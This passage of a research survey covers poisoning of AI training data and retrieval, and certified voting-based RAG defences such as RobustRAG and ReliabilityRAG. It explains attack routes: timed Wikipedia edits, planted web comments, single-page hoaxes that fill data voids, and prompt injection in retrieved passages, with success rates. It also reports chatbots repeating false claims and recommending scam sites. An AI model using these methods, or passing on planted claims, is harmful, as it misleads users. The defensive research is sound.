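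The remedy is for the dataset's maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, have added hashes since Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download tool can now check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Enforcing the check on CC-3M would also discard over 60% of the images still available, which gives developers a good reason to leave it off. Of the dataset's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, since websites often resize or re-encode their pictures.

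### Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots, which the site produces twice a month. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. The copying follows a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict the copying time of most articles to within about half an hour.

The researchers made no edits themselves. In 18 months of edit history, about a third of reversions took more than an hour, and the researchers estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would reach the English snapshot. In the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

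If 6.5% of an attacker's edits ended up in a snapshot, getting 250 altered articles into it would take about 3,850 edits. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' addresses, so an attacker probably couldn't make that many. An attacker who picked neglected articles would need fewer edits.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

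### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and many of these let strangers post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page ends with the comment in the training data:

- 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl had comments.
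- Of the comments planted on such pages, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text.
- Filters for format, language and quality kept 5.5% of those.

Multiplied together, these give 0.13%, so placing 250 comments would take attempts on about 190,000 random pages. An attacker who first looked for pages with comments would need to try only about 6,300.

These numbers probably make the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged under 40 words, whereas each of the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments had about 1,700 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need over thirty times as many comments. Graf and colleagues also inserted their comments into saved copies of pages and posted only to their own test sites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam protection on real websites.

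Advertisements, another way to put text on someone else's page, failed completely because the main crawlers save a version of the page without the ad's text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the signal from gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

### Deliberate junk in a public web archive

Some website owners who object to AI training already feed junk to the crawlers that collect training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many pretraining datasets. In the first half of 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three sources of this junk. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and 14 came from Poison Fountain, which serves plausible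 text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers also found one Nepenthes page, captured in 2025, in the released pretraining dataset FineWeb.

These documents don't share a trigger or a target behaviour, so they aren't a backdoor attack. They are evidence that junk can get in, but the researchers didn't train any models on them.

The filter results are more worrying. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Someone would first have to upload the code to a code repository. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose passed, depending on which of three sets of web text filters was used. These filters check features such as punctuation, repetition and style, which are the same in a false statement in good prose as in a true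 one. Poisoned examples from three published attacks also passed at nearly the same rates as clean versions.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case involving live assistants is Pravda, which Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes as a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them (one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day), which led some researchers to suspect that the network's real audience was AI systems.

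In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok. The Decoder reports that the test used 15 false stories the network had spread, and that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions each, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

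The 34 citations were unevenly spread over the questions. Each question produced 32 answers, which gives the following rates:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found only on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows no Pravda links even for one of NewsGuard's own questions, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social claim and another that NewsGuard had tested, and no Pravda links appeared.

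Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. A network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on some narrow claims, especially those that it or its sources made up, and the researchers note that someone can create a data void on purpose. An article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, likewise argues that the two audits are compatible. The main disagreement is over how often a normal user would ask such a question, and Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that this is rare.

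Neither audit shows that Pravda's articles have changed a model's weights, because a chatbot that cites a page has usually found it through a search.

### One new page

In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried the same thing with a single article on a personal website with little traffic. The article ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put Germain first after an invented contest in South Dakota. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating this to anyone who asked about the subject. Google's Gemini app copied the page almost word for word, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so the success rate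 can't be compared with the laboratory figures.

Germain had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, Scientific American's host searched Google for them, and the AI summary described two of them as real people.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival page about a later contest with a different winner, but the AI answer still named Germain. By that time, Germain's claim appeared on the original page, in the BBC's report and in several blog posts.

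The attacker's share of the pages relevant to the question explains both results. Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page made up all of the evidence. With nine other pages, it would have made up 10%. Notopoulos was like an attacker facing existing sources, although those sources all went back to another made-up claim.

An attacker's page also has to compete with other pages for a place in the search results. Shah and Ozgur put their false article at the top, but on the live web an attacker has to outrank other pages to get there, which should be much harder on a well-covered subject.

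A more systematic test from October 2026 fits this explanation. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about several topics on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four English-language tools cited an invented concept within a week. There were no honest pages about the invented concept, and the posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

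This can also happen outside of tests. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), the ProPublica journalist Justin Elliott describes how Google's AI answers drew on a fake website for a supposed multinational oil storage company. The phone numbers listed online for the company also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

### What the companies have done

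Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later repeated the hot dog question, Google's summary no longer named any journalist, and ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story misinformation. The companies may have intervened, or their systems may have found the many new articles that explained the hoax. Either way, the change fixed only this question, and other poorly covered questions remain as vulnerable as before.

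On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI answers in its search engine. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that the update adds no new rules for websites. Google may take action against sites that break the policies, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

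Dishonest pages were still reaching users that November. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were. Perplexity showed risky sites, such as shops impersonating the real retailer, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Smaller brands fared worst, and they probably have fewer genuine pages to compete with a fake one. The people behind these sites may have been aiming at ordinary search engines rather than chatbots.

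## How does voting over separately read passages limit an attacker?

An operator who expects a few bad pages among the search results can have the model read each page separately and then combine the answers, so that a bad page spoils only one of them. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a system called RobustRAG on this idea and worked out what an attacker could still do to it.

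RobustRAG divides the k retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group, has the language model answer the question from each group alone, and combines the answers. The model never reads two groups together, so a false passage that calls other information outdated can't change how the model reads an accurate passage in another group. Dekel and colleagues also kept documents from influencing one another, but their model still wrote its answer from all of them at once.

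The attacker in this analysis knows everything about the system, including the query and the model's weights, and can inject up to k' passages with any content at any rank. The system still reads only k passages, so each injected passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one, and k' injections leave the top k − k' honest passages.

### Counting votes

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question, where each passage produces a vote for one of the options. Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading option among the top k − k' honest passages, and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. The attacker can add at most k' votes to the runner-up, so the leading option wins whenever

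$$v_1 - v_2 > k' .$$

This is a certificate. It holds whatever the injected passages contain, because the worst any of them can do is vote for the runner-up.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the system retrieves ten honest passages. In order of rank, their votes are Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, no answer, Sydney, then Canberra four times. To change the answer, an attacker makes every injected passage vote for Sydney.

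| Injected passages | Honest votes left (Canberra–Sydney) | Honest lead | Final vote (Canberra–Sydney) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7–2 | 5 | 7–2 |
| 1 | 6–2 | 4 | 6–3 |
| 2 | 5–2 | 3 | 5–4 |
| 3 | 4–2 | 2 | 4–5 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 1 | 3–6 |

The honest lead exceeds the number of injected passages when there are one or two, but not when there are three, so the threshold breakdown point of this answer is 3/10 of the context. An attacker who wants the system to answer "Melbourne", which has no honest votes, needs four injected passages, because Melbourne would lose 4–3 with three votes and win 4–3 with four.

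The order of the honest passages also matters. If the passage with no answer had been last in the list and a Sydney passage second to last, the first two injected passages would not have removed any votes for Canberra. The attacker would have needed four passages to force a tie and five to win.

When all the honest passages agree, the answer is safe as long as the honest passages (k − k') outnumber the injected ones (k'). With ten passages, the vote can withstand four injected ones, and a fifth produces a 5–5 tie. The median has the same limit of one half.

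### Capped contributions

The certificate works because each passage contributes at most one vote. In Ke and Avella Medina's inequality, bad points can move an estimate when their combined pull at least matches the resistance of the clean data. In a vote, each item has a pull of at most 1 and the resistance is the honest lead, $v_1 - v_2$, so the attacker can threaten the answer when k' is at least $v_1 - v_2$. The cap on a vote limits the effect of one passage, as the median's bounded influence function limits the effect of one data point, while the mean and softmax attention have no such cap.

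The cap holds only if each passage gets one vote. If a passage earned a vote each time it named an option, a single passage that repeated "Sydney" a hundred times would win, and the breakdown point would fall to 1/10. The cap also requires isolation, because a bad passage that could alter the votes of honest passages would do more damage than its own vote could.

Xiang had earlier used the same combination against malicious stickers in images. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture, so a sticker affects few features. It then combines the features with a robust rule. *DetectorGuard* (2021) applies the approach to object detection and clips the features so that a few corrupted ones have little influence.

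### Voting with keywords

Most questions have no list of options. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer to a question about mountains, but a program that compares whole strings would count them as different votes. Xiang and colleagues' first solution is to count words:

1. The model answers from each group separately, or says "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. Let n be the number of groups that produce an answer.
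2. A program extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer, such as names, nouns and numbers, and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer adds nothing to its count.
3. The program keeps the words whose count is at least μ = min(αn, β), where α and β are settings that the operator chooses.
4. The model answers the question again, using only the kept words, in alphabetical order, and no passages.

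For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. Suppose the attacker injects one passage, and six of the nine honest passages give an answer. Five of these mention Everest, two mention Nepal and one mentions K2. If the injected passage also gives an answer, n is 7 and μ is 1.4, so a word needs a count of at least 2.

| Keyword | Count in honest answers | Highest count with the injected answer | Outcome |
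|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 5 | 6 | Always kept |
| Nepal | 2 | 3 | Always kept |
| K2 | 1 | 2 | Kept if the attacker mentions it |
| Fuji | 0 | 1 | Never kept |

More generally, suppose e injected passages lead to an answer. Words with an honest count of at least μ are always included, because the attacker can't lower a count, and words with an honest count below μ − e never are. The attacker can only affect whether the words between these two limits are included.

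The example therefore has only two possible keyword sets, one with K2 and one without. To certify the answer, a program runs the last step on both. If the model answers "Everest" each time, no injected passage can change that. For longer answers that are scored rather than marked right or wrong, the certificate is the lowest score over all possible keyword sets. The number of sets doubles with each word the attacker controls, so Xiang and colleagues count a query as uncertified if the attacker controls more than 15.

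The guarantee also requires μ to be larger than e, since otherwise the injected answers can get any word they share onto the list. With α at 0.2 and ten passages, μ is never more than 2, so two injected passages can always add a word of the attacker's choice. One is enough if fewer than five honest passages give an answer. Higher thresholds block more of the attacker's words, but they also remove more honest ones. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds improved certified robustness.

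A keyword filter can therefore fail well before a majority vote would. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with RobustRAG, reports a test of the keyword method on questions for which every retrieved passage originally contained the correct answer. When the researchers replaced four of the ten passages with malicious ones, accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell to about 26%, although most of the passages were still honest.

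### Voting on each token

Reducing a long answer to a few keywords loses much of its content, so Xiang and colleagues also developed a method that combines the passages while the model writes. For each new token, the model takes each passage separately, along with the question and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible token. The system leaves out passages for which the model would almost certainly say "I don't know" and adds up the probabilities from the rest.

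If the token with the highest total leads the next one by more than a margin η, the system writes that token. Otherwise, it writes the token that the model predicts from the question alone. The attacker can't influence this fallback token directly, because no retrieved text goes into its prediction.

A probability can't exceed 1, so k' injected passages can change the lead of one token over another by at most k'. Let A and B be the highest and second-highest token totals from the honest passages. If A − B is greater than η + k', the leading token still leads by more than η after any attack, and the system always writes it. A different token would need a lead of more than η to win. The injected passages can give it a lead of at most k' − (A − B), so it can't win if A − B is greater than k' − η.

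With one injected passage, the possible outcomes are as follows. "Either" means the attacker may be able to switch the system between the leading token and the fallback, but can't introduce any other token.

| Honest lead A − B | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | Leading token | Leading token | Leading token |
| More than 3, up to 5 | Leading token | Leading token | Either |
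| More than 2, up to 3 | Leading token | Leading token | Fallback |
| More than 1, up to 2 | Leading token | Either | Fallback |
| More than 0, up to 1 | No guarantee | Either | Fallback |

When η is 0, the rule is the voting certificate with fractional votes. When η is k' or higher, the attacker can never choose a token freely and can at most make the system rely on what the model learned in training. To certify a whole answer, a program follows every possible sequence of tokens and takes the lowest score among the finished texts.

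The fallback is safe from injected text but may be inaccurate. Without retrieval, Mistral answered only 8% of one set of news questions correctly. Xiang and colleagues therefore set η to 0 for short answers and to 1 or 4 for biographies, where grammar and context determine many of the tokens anyway.

Summing probabilities keeps each passage's contribution to a token's score between 0 and 1. If the system summed their logarithms instead, a single passage that led the model to assign the correct token a probability close to zero could prevent that token from being chosen, because the logarithm has no lower limit.

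### Certified accuracy with one bad passage in ten

Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three sets: Natural Questions, RealtimeQA, which asks about recent news, and a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. They also requested 50 biographies. Google Search supplied the top ten passages for each query, each passage formed its own group, and the attacker could inject one passage. Certified accuracy is the share of questions the system provably answers correctly whatever that passage contains, and it is zero for an undefended system.

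| Questions | Model | Method | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Mistral 7B | Majority vote | 81% | 71% |
| Multiple choice | Llama 2 7B | Majority vote | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA | Mistral 7B | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA | Mistral 7B | Tokens | 62% | 37% |
| RealtimeQA | Llama 2 7B | Keywords | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA | Llama 2 7B | Tokens | 61% | 31% |
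| Natural Questions | Mistral 7B | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral 7B | Tokens | 62% | 29% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B | Keywords | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B | Tokens | 53% | 36% |

With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 9 or 10 percentage points, which is too large to tell which of the two methods is better for free text. The gap between multiple choice and free text is much larger than this margin. A fixed list of options probably helps because every passage that supports an answer adds a full vote to it, whereas different wordings split the support for a free-text answer.

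An attacker can't necessarily capture every question outside the certified accuracy. With Mistral and keywords on RealtimeQA, 29% of the answers were wrong without an attack, and another 33% were correct but had no guarantee. The scoring rule counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, so a certified answer could in principle also contain a false one.

For biographies, another language model scored the texts from 0 to 100. Certified scores ranged from 38.8 to 51.2, compared with 62.2 to 71.2 without an attack. When there were too many possible texts to score, the researchers scored a random sample of 100. The lowest score in a sample is only an estimate, because the sample may not include the worst text.

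Certified accuracy falls as the attacker injects more passages. On the multiple-choice questions, it was above 50% with three bad passages out of ten and zero with five, as expected from the vote count.

An attacker who can overwrite any passage is more dangerous than one who can only inject passages, because overwriting can remove the best evidence instead of the lowest-ranked passage. With one overwritten passage, Mistral's certified accuracy on multiple choice was 59% instead of 71%. On RealtimeQA, certified accuracy fell from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with tokens.

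### Results against actual attacks

The researchers also ran two known attacks, each with one malicious passage among the ten. One was prompt injection, in which the passage contains an instruction to give the attacker's answer. The other used false text, following Zou and colleagues. The researchers repeated the malicious content several times within the passage to make the attacks stronger.

| Questions and model | Attack | Success without a defence | With keywords | With tokens |
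|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral | Prompt injection | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| RealtimeQA, Mistral | False text | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| RealtimeQA, Llama 2 | Prompt injection | 97% | 12% | 5% |
| RealtimeQA, Llama 2 | False text | 76% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | Prompt injection | 85% | 11% | 7% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | False text | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 | Prompt injection | 93% | 10% | 6% |
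| Natural Questions, Llama 2 | False text | 38% | 9% | 5% |

Mistral with keywords also kept 72% accuracy on RealtimeQA under both attacks, compared with 5% and 16% for the undefended system. Neither attack succeeded on any of the biographies with either method.

A separate group, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), obtained broadly similar results in *PRA-RAG*. They tested the keyword method with eight passages, a fifth of them poisoned using Zou and colleagues' method. On three datasets, the attack succeeded for 9% to 24% of questions with Mistral and 7% to 10% with Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model. Without a defence, the rates were 18% to 48%.

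### Accuracy, speed and group size

Reading passages separately sometimes lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Llama 2's accuracy on questions fell by at most 4 percentage points, and the keyword method raised it on RealtimeQA from 61% to 64%. With the token method, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell 7 points, from 69% to 62%. GPT-3.5, which Xiang and colleagues tested only with the keyword method, dropped 9 points on RealtimeQA, from 65.4% to 56.4%.

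The defence reduces quality more for long texts, at least with the keyword method, which lowered Mistral's biography score from 78.4 to 64.8. With the token method and η at 1, the score was 71.2. Shen and colleagues found the same problem in a newer model, GPT-4o mini, whose biography score fell from 81 to 61 with keywords. On RealtimeQA, the defence lowered the same model's accuracy without an attack from 77% to 71%. A prompt injection in the top-ranked passage then reduced accuracy only to 68%, compared with 49% without the defence.

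RobustRAG calls the model once per passage, but each call reads much less text, so handling ten passages does not take ten times as long. On Xiang and colleagues' hardware, it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the ordinary system. For example, a multiple-choice question took 0.62 seconds instead of 0.38. The time depends heavily on the implementation. Tan and colleagues measured 26 to 27 seconds per question for the keyword method, compared with 7 to 17 seconds for two other defences.

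The token method also needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not try it with GPT-3.5 because it would have required a separate call to OpenAI's service for each token and each passage.

Larger groups can recover some of the lost accuracy, because the model has more evidence for each answer. But they also leave fewer votes, and one bad passage spoils its whole group's vote. With g passages per group, there are k/g groups, rounded up, and the honest groups must outnumber the spoiled ones. The table assumes that all honest groups agree and that every bad passage lands in a different group, which is the worst placement for the defence.

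| Passages per group | Votes | Bad passages that a unanimous honest vote survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Putting all ten passages in a single group is ordinary RAG, which has no protection. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with Mistral on RealtimeQA, groups of three eliminated the token method's 7-point loss and kept some certified robustness. Ordinary and certified accuracy also improved as they raised the number of retrieved passages, k, from 2 to 20 with one bad passage, although the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked passages contain less useful information.

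### A certificate compared with surviving an attack

For Mistral with keywords on RealtimeQA, the certified accuracy was 38% and the accuracy under both attacks was 72%. The accuracy under the worst possible injected passage lies between these figures, because the proof guarantees at least 38% and the attacks already reduce it to 72%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof might narrow this range.

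A defence without a certificate has only the upper limit, which can be very misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods adapted to each, and none held up. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) likewise warns that results on a fixed set of attacks overstate a defence's protection. The highest attack success rate against RobustRAG, 15%, also comes from attacks not designed to beat it, so that figure could rise. RobustRAG's certified accuracy already allows for an attacker who fully knows the defence.

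However, an operator can compute these certificates only for test questions, where the clean passages and the correct answer are known. For a new question from a user, an operator using a majority vote can instead check the winning option's lead. Replacing one passage changes the lead by at most two votes, so if the lead is more than 2k' votes, k' malicious passages cannot have changed the result. For instance, an 8–1 vote would have had the same winner if any three passages had been replaced.

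The guarantee also holds only up to the stated number of bad passages. Zou and colleagues' five texts per question nearly filled a context of five passages, and no way of combining the answers could have helped. Xiang and colleagues regard web search as the natural use for their method, because an attacker would find it hard to take over most of a search engine's top results. They suggest combining their method with defences that keep bad passages from being retrieved.

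The models in the main experiments date from 2023 or earlier. The voting inequality holds for any model, but the certified percentages depend on how well a model answers from a single passage, so researchers would have to measure them again for current models. Undefended systems were still vulnerable in *Architecture Matters* (2026), where an attack that portrays the correct answer as outdated succeeded against ordinary RAG on more than 80% of answerable questions.

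## When does aggregation over retrieved evidence fail, and what do newer methods add?

When all ten retrieved passages support the right answer, a majority vote raises the number an attacker has to plant from one, which is often enough without a defence, to five for a tie or six for a win. That is still tiny compared with the size of a corpus. For the 2,681,468 texts of Natural Questions, the figures are as follows:

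| Passages the system reads | Planted passages that tie a unanimous vote | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.00019% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.0009% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.02% |
| 54,170 | 27,085 | 1% |

To make the attacker supply 1% of the corpus, the system would have to read about 54,000 passages per question, and nearly all of them would be irrelevant. The table also assumes that every honest passage contains the right answer, which is rarely true.

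### Where the honest majority breaks down

A passage adds no vote if the model finds no answer in it. Shen and colleagues found that the correct answer appeared word for word in an average of 31% of the passages Google returned for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. Some of the other passages may have given it in different words. But if only three passages out of ten support the answer and the other seven yield none, three planted passages can tie the vote and four can win it. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, criticise answer voting partly because it needs the retriever to find many good passages, which they say rarely happens.

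Copies are another problem, because a vote treats passages as independent. Suppose six of the ten passages reprint the same news agency report. Anyone who gets a false statement into that report controls six votes. The ten passages come from only five sources, so the breakdown point is 6/10 of the passages but 1/5 of the sources. An attacker can also publish several versions of one text, and Naphade's experiments suggest that models give paraphrases considerable weight.

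Dependence between passages also affects how to interpret tests of these defences. To study attacks with several malicious passages, Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant search results with paraphrases of the relevant ones. This isolates the effect of the number of malicious passages, but it makes the other passages agree far more than they would in a real search.

Honest sources can also share an error, and no way of counting their answers can remove a mistake that most of them make. If seven of ten pages still name a minister who left office last week and three name the successor, a vote returns the former minister. The certificate protects this wrong answer just as it would a right one, so a few new pages with the correct name can't change it.

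Some questions require combining several passages. To find out where a film's director was born, a model may need one page about the film and another about the director. HotpotQA consists of such questions. In the tests reported in *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), when there was no attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points on Natural Questions, depending on the model, and by 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA. It also gave less protection on HotpotQA, where one poisoned document in ten succeeded for 23% to 34% of queries, compared with 6% to 18% on Natural Questions.

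Contested questions may have no single right answer, so honest sources may not form a majority. If they split evenly, one extra document decides the vote. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority and, without one, would favour the view of the highest-ranked documents. They suggest that a system could detect several large groups of compatible sources, then either report each group's view or ask the user to clarify the question.

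### Keeping the largest group without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, the method of Shen and colleagues, uses separate answers to choose documents, then lets the model read the chosen documents together:

1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
2. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
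4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
5. The model answers again from the full text of the documents in that set.

For example, if documents 1 and 3 say Canberra and documents 2 and 4 say Sydney, each pair is free of contradictions. The system keeps 1 and 3 because document 1 ranks first. In such a tie, the system would keep an attacker's answer if the attacker controlled the top result.

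The largest set consists of exactly the honest documents whenever k' is less than k/2, provided that the contradiction checker never errs, the honest documents all agree, and each malicious document contradicts all of them. This is the same limit as for a unanimous vote.

A second theorem allows for errors. It assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious. With m honest documents, let ε₁ be the chance that the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a malicious answer. The theorem requires

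$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m},$$

where μ is a constant below 1/2, δ is a small positive constant and e is about 2.718. The chance that a malicious document gets into the chosen set then falls exponentially as k grows.

For 20 documents, four of them malicious, setting μ to 1/4 allows an ε₂ of up to about 25% but an ε₁ of only 1.6%. The limit on ε₁ also shrinks as m grows, so the checker must become more accurate as the system reads more documents. In simulations with an ε₁ of 5% and an ε₂ of 20% or 40%, malicious documents were almost never included until there were more than about three among 10 documents or seven among 20, which suggests that the theorem is conservative. But both the proof and the simulations treat the checker's errors as independent, and a malicious passage that avoids contradicting one honest answer may well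 avoid contradicting all of them.

The main practical gain is in long answers, since the model no longer has to write from a list of keywords. With GPT-4o mini, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 on biographies without an attack and 78 to 79 with one malicious document in ten, whereas RobustRAG's keyword method scored about 61 with or without the attack. On RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy fell from 76% to 70% when the malicious document ranked first and stayed at 76% when it ranked last. With Mistral and four malicious documents in ten, its accuracy was about 52%, twice that of the keyword method, although these contexts contained the added paraphrases.

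Reading the chosen documents together should also help with questions that need several passages, but only if the first step keeps those passages. For example, if the question is where a film's director was born, a page that names the director but not the birthplace may produce "I don't know" and be dropped before the final answer.

### Consensus among embeddings

Two other methods compare vectors and don't need a separate answer from each passage. PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, forms every group of n passages from the K retrieved ones and represents each group by joining its passages' vectors. It then picks the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's passage vectors.

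The method relies on most groups being free of poison. With ε poisoned passages, this means

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac12\binom{K}{n}.$$

One bad passage spoils every group that includes it, so the tolerable share is well below one half. For groups of three, the size used in the main tests, the condition gives:

| Retrieved passages | Poisoned | Clean groups | Clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
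| 8 | 1 | 35 of 56 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 20 of 56 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 84 of 120 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 56 of 120 | No |
| 20 | 3 | 680 of 1,140 | Yes |
| 20 | 4 | 560 of 1,140 | No |

Even with a very large K, groups of three can tolerate at most about 21% poisoned passages.

The theorem of Tan and colleagues limits how far poison can move the chosen group's vector. If a ball of radius R around the original choice still contains more than half of the groups after any allowed attack, the vector moves by at most 2R. A practical approximation raises this limit to three times an estimated radius. In their main tests under attack, the average bound ranged from about 48° to 134°. Two vectors at 90° have no similarity, which means that many of these bounds don't rule out a complete change of meaning. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the answer changes.

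The paper's appendix assumes that most clean groups lie inside a ball and that every group containing poison lies outside it by some margin. Without that margin, no distance-based method can reliably pick a clean group. This assumption about groups is similar to the strict separability of poisoned and clean passages that the paper says its method does not require.

The measured results are better than the theorem alone would suggest. With one poisoned passage in eight, four existing attacks each succeeded on at most 9% of questions across six models and three datasets. Low attack success did not always mean more correct answers. With Mistral on HotpotQA, PRA-RAG reduced the success of Zou and colleagues' attack to 3%, compared with 24% for RobustRAG, but its accuracy was 37% against RobustRAG's 56%. Attack success stayed at 3% or less with four poisoned passages in twenty, even though clean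 groups no longer have a majority there. The theory doesn't explain this result, which probably depends on how easily those particular poisoned texts stand out.

Quan and colleagues measure how each document affects a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors. The encoder processes the question alone and then with each document, and the method records how its internal state shifts. The method subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of the remaining shifts, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Like the ordinary median, it has a breakdown point of about one half. The method removes documents whose shifts lie far from this centre or from their nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the retrieved set, rounded up.

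Their theorem guarantees that all the remaining documents are honest if the poisoned ones are a minority, the honest ones form a tight cluster and the poisoned ones lie far enough outside it. Let r be the length of the average honest vector after the subtraction, and Δ the largest distance between any two honest vectors. One of the conditions is

$$r > \frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta .$$

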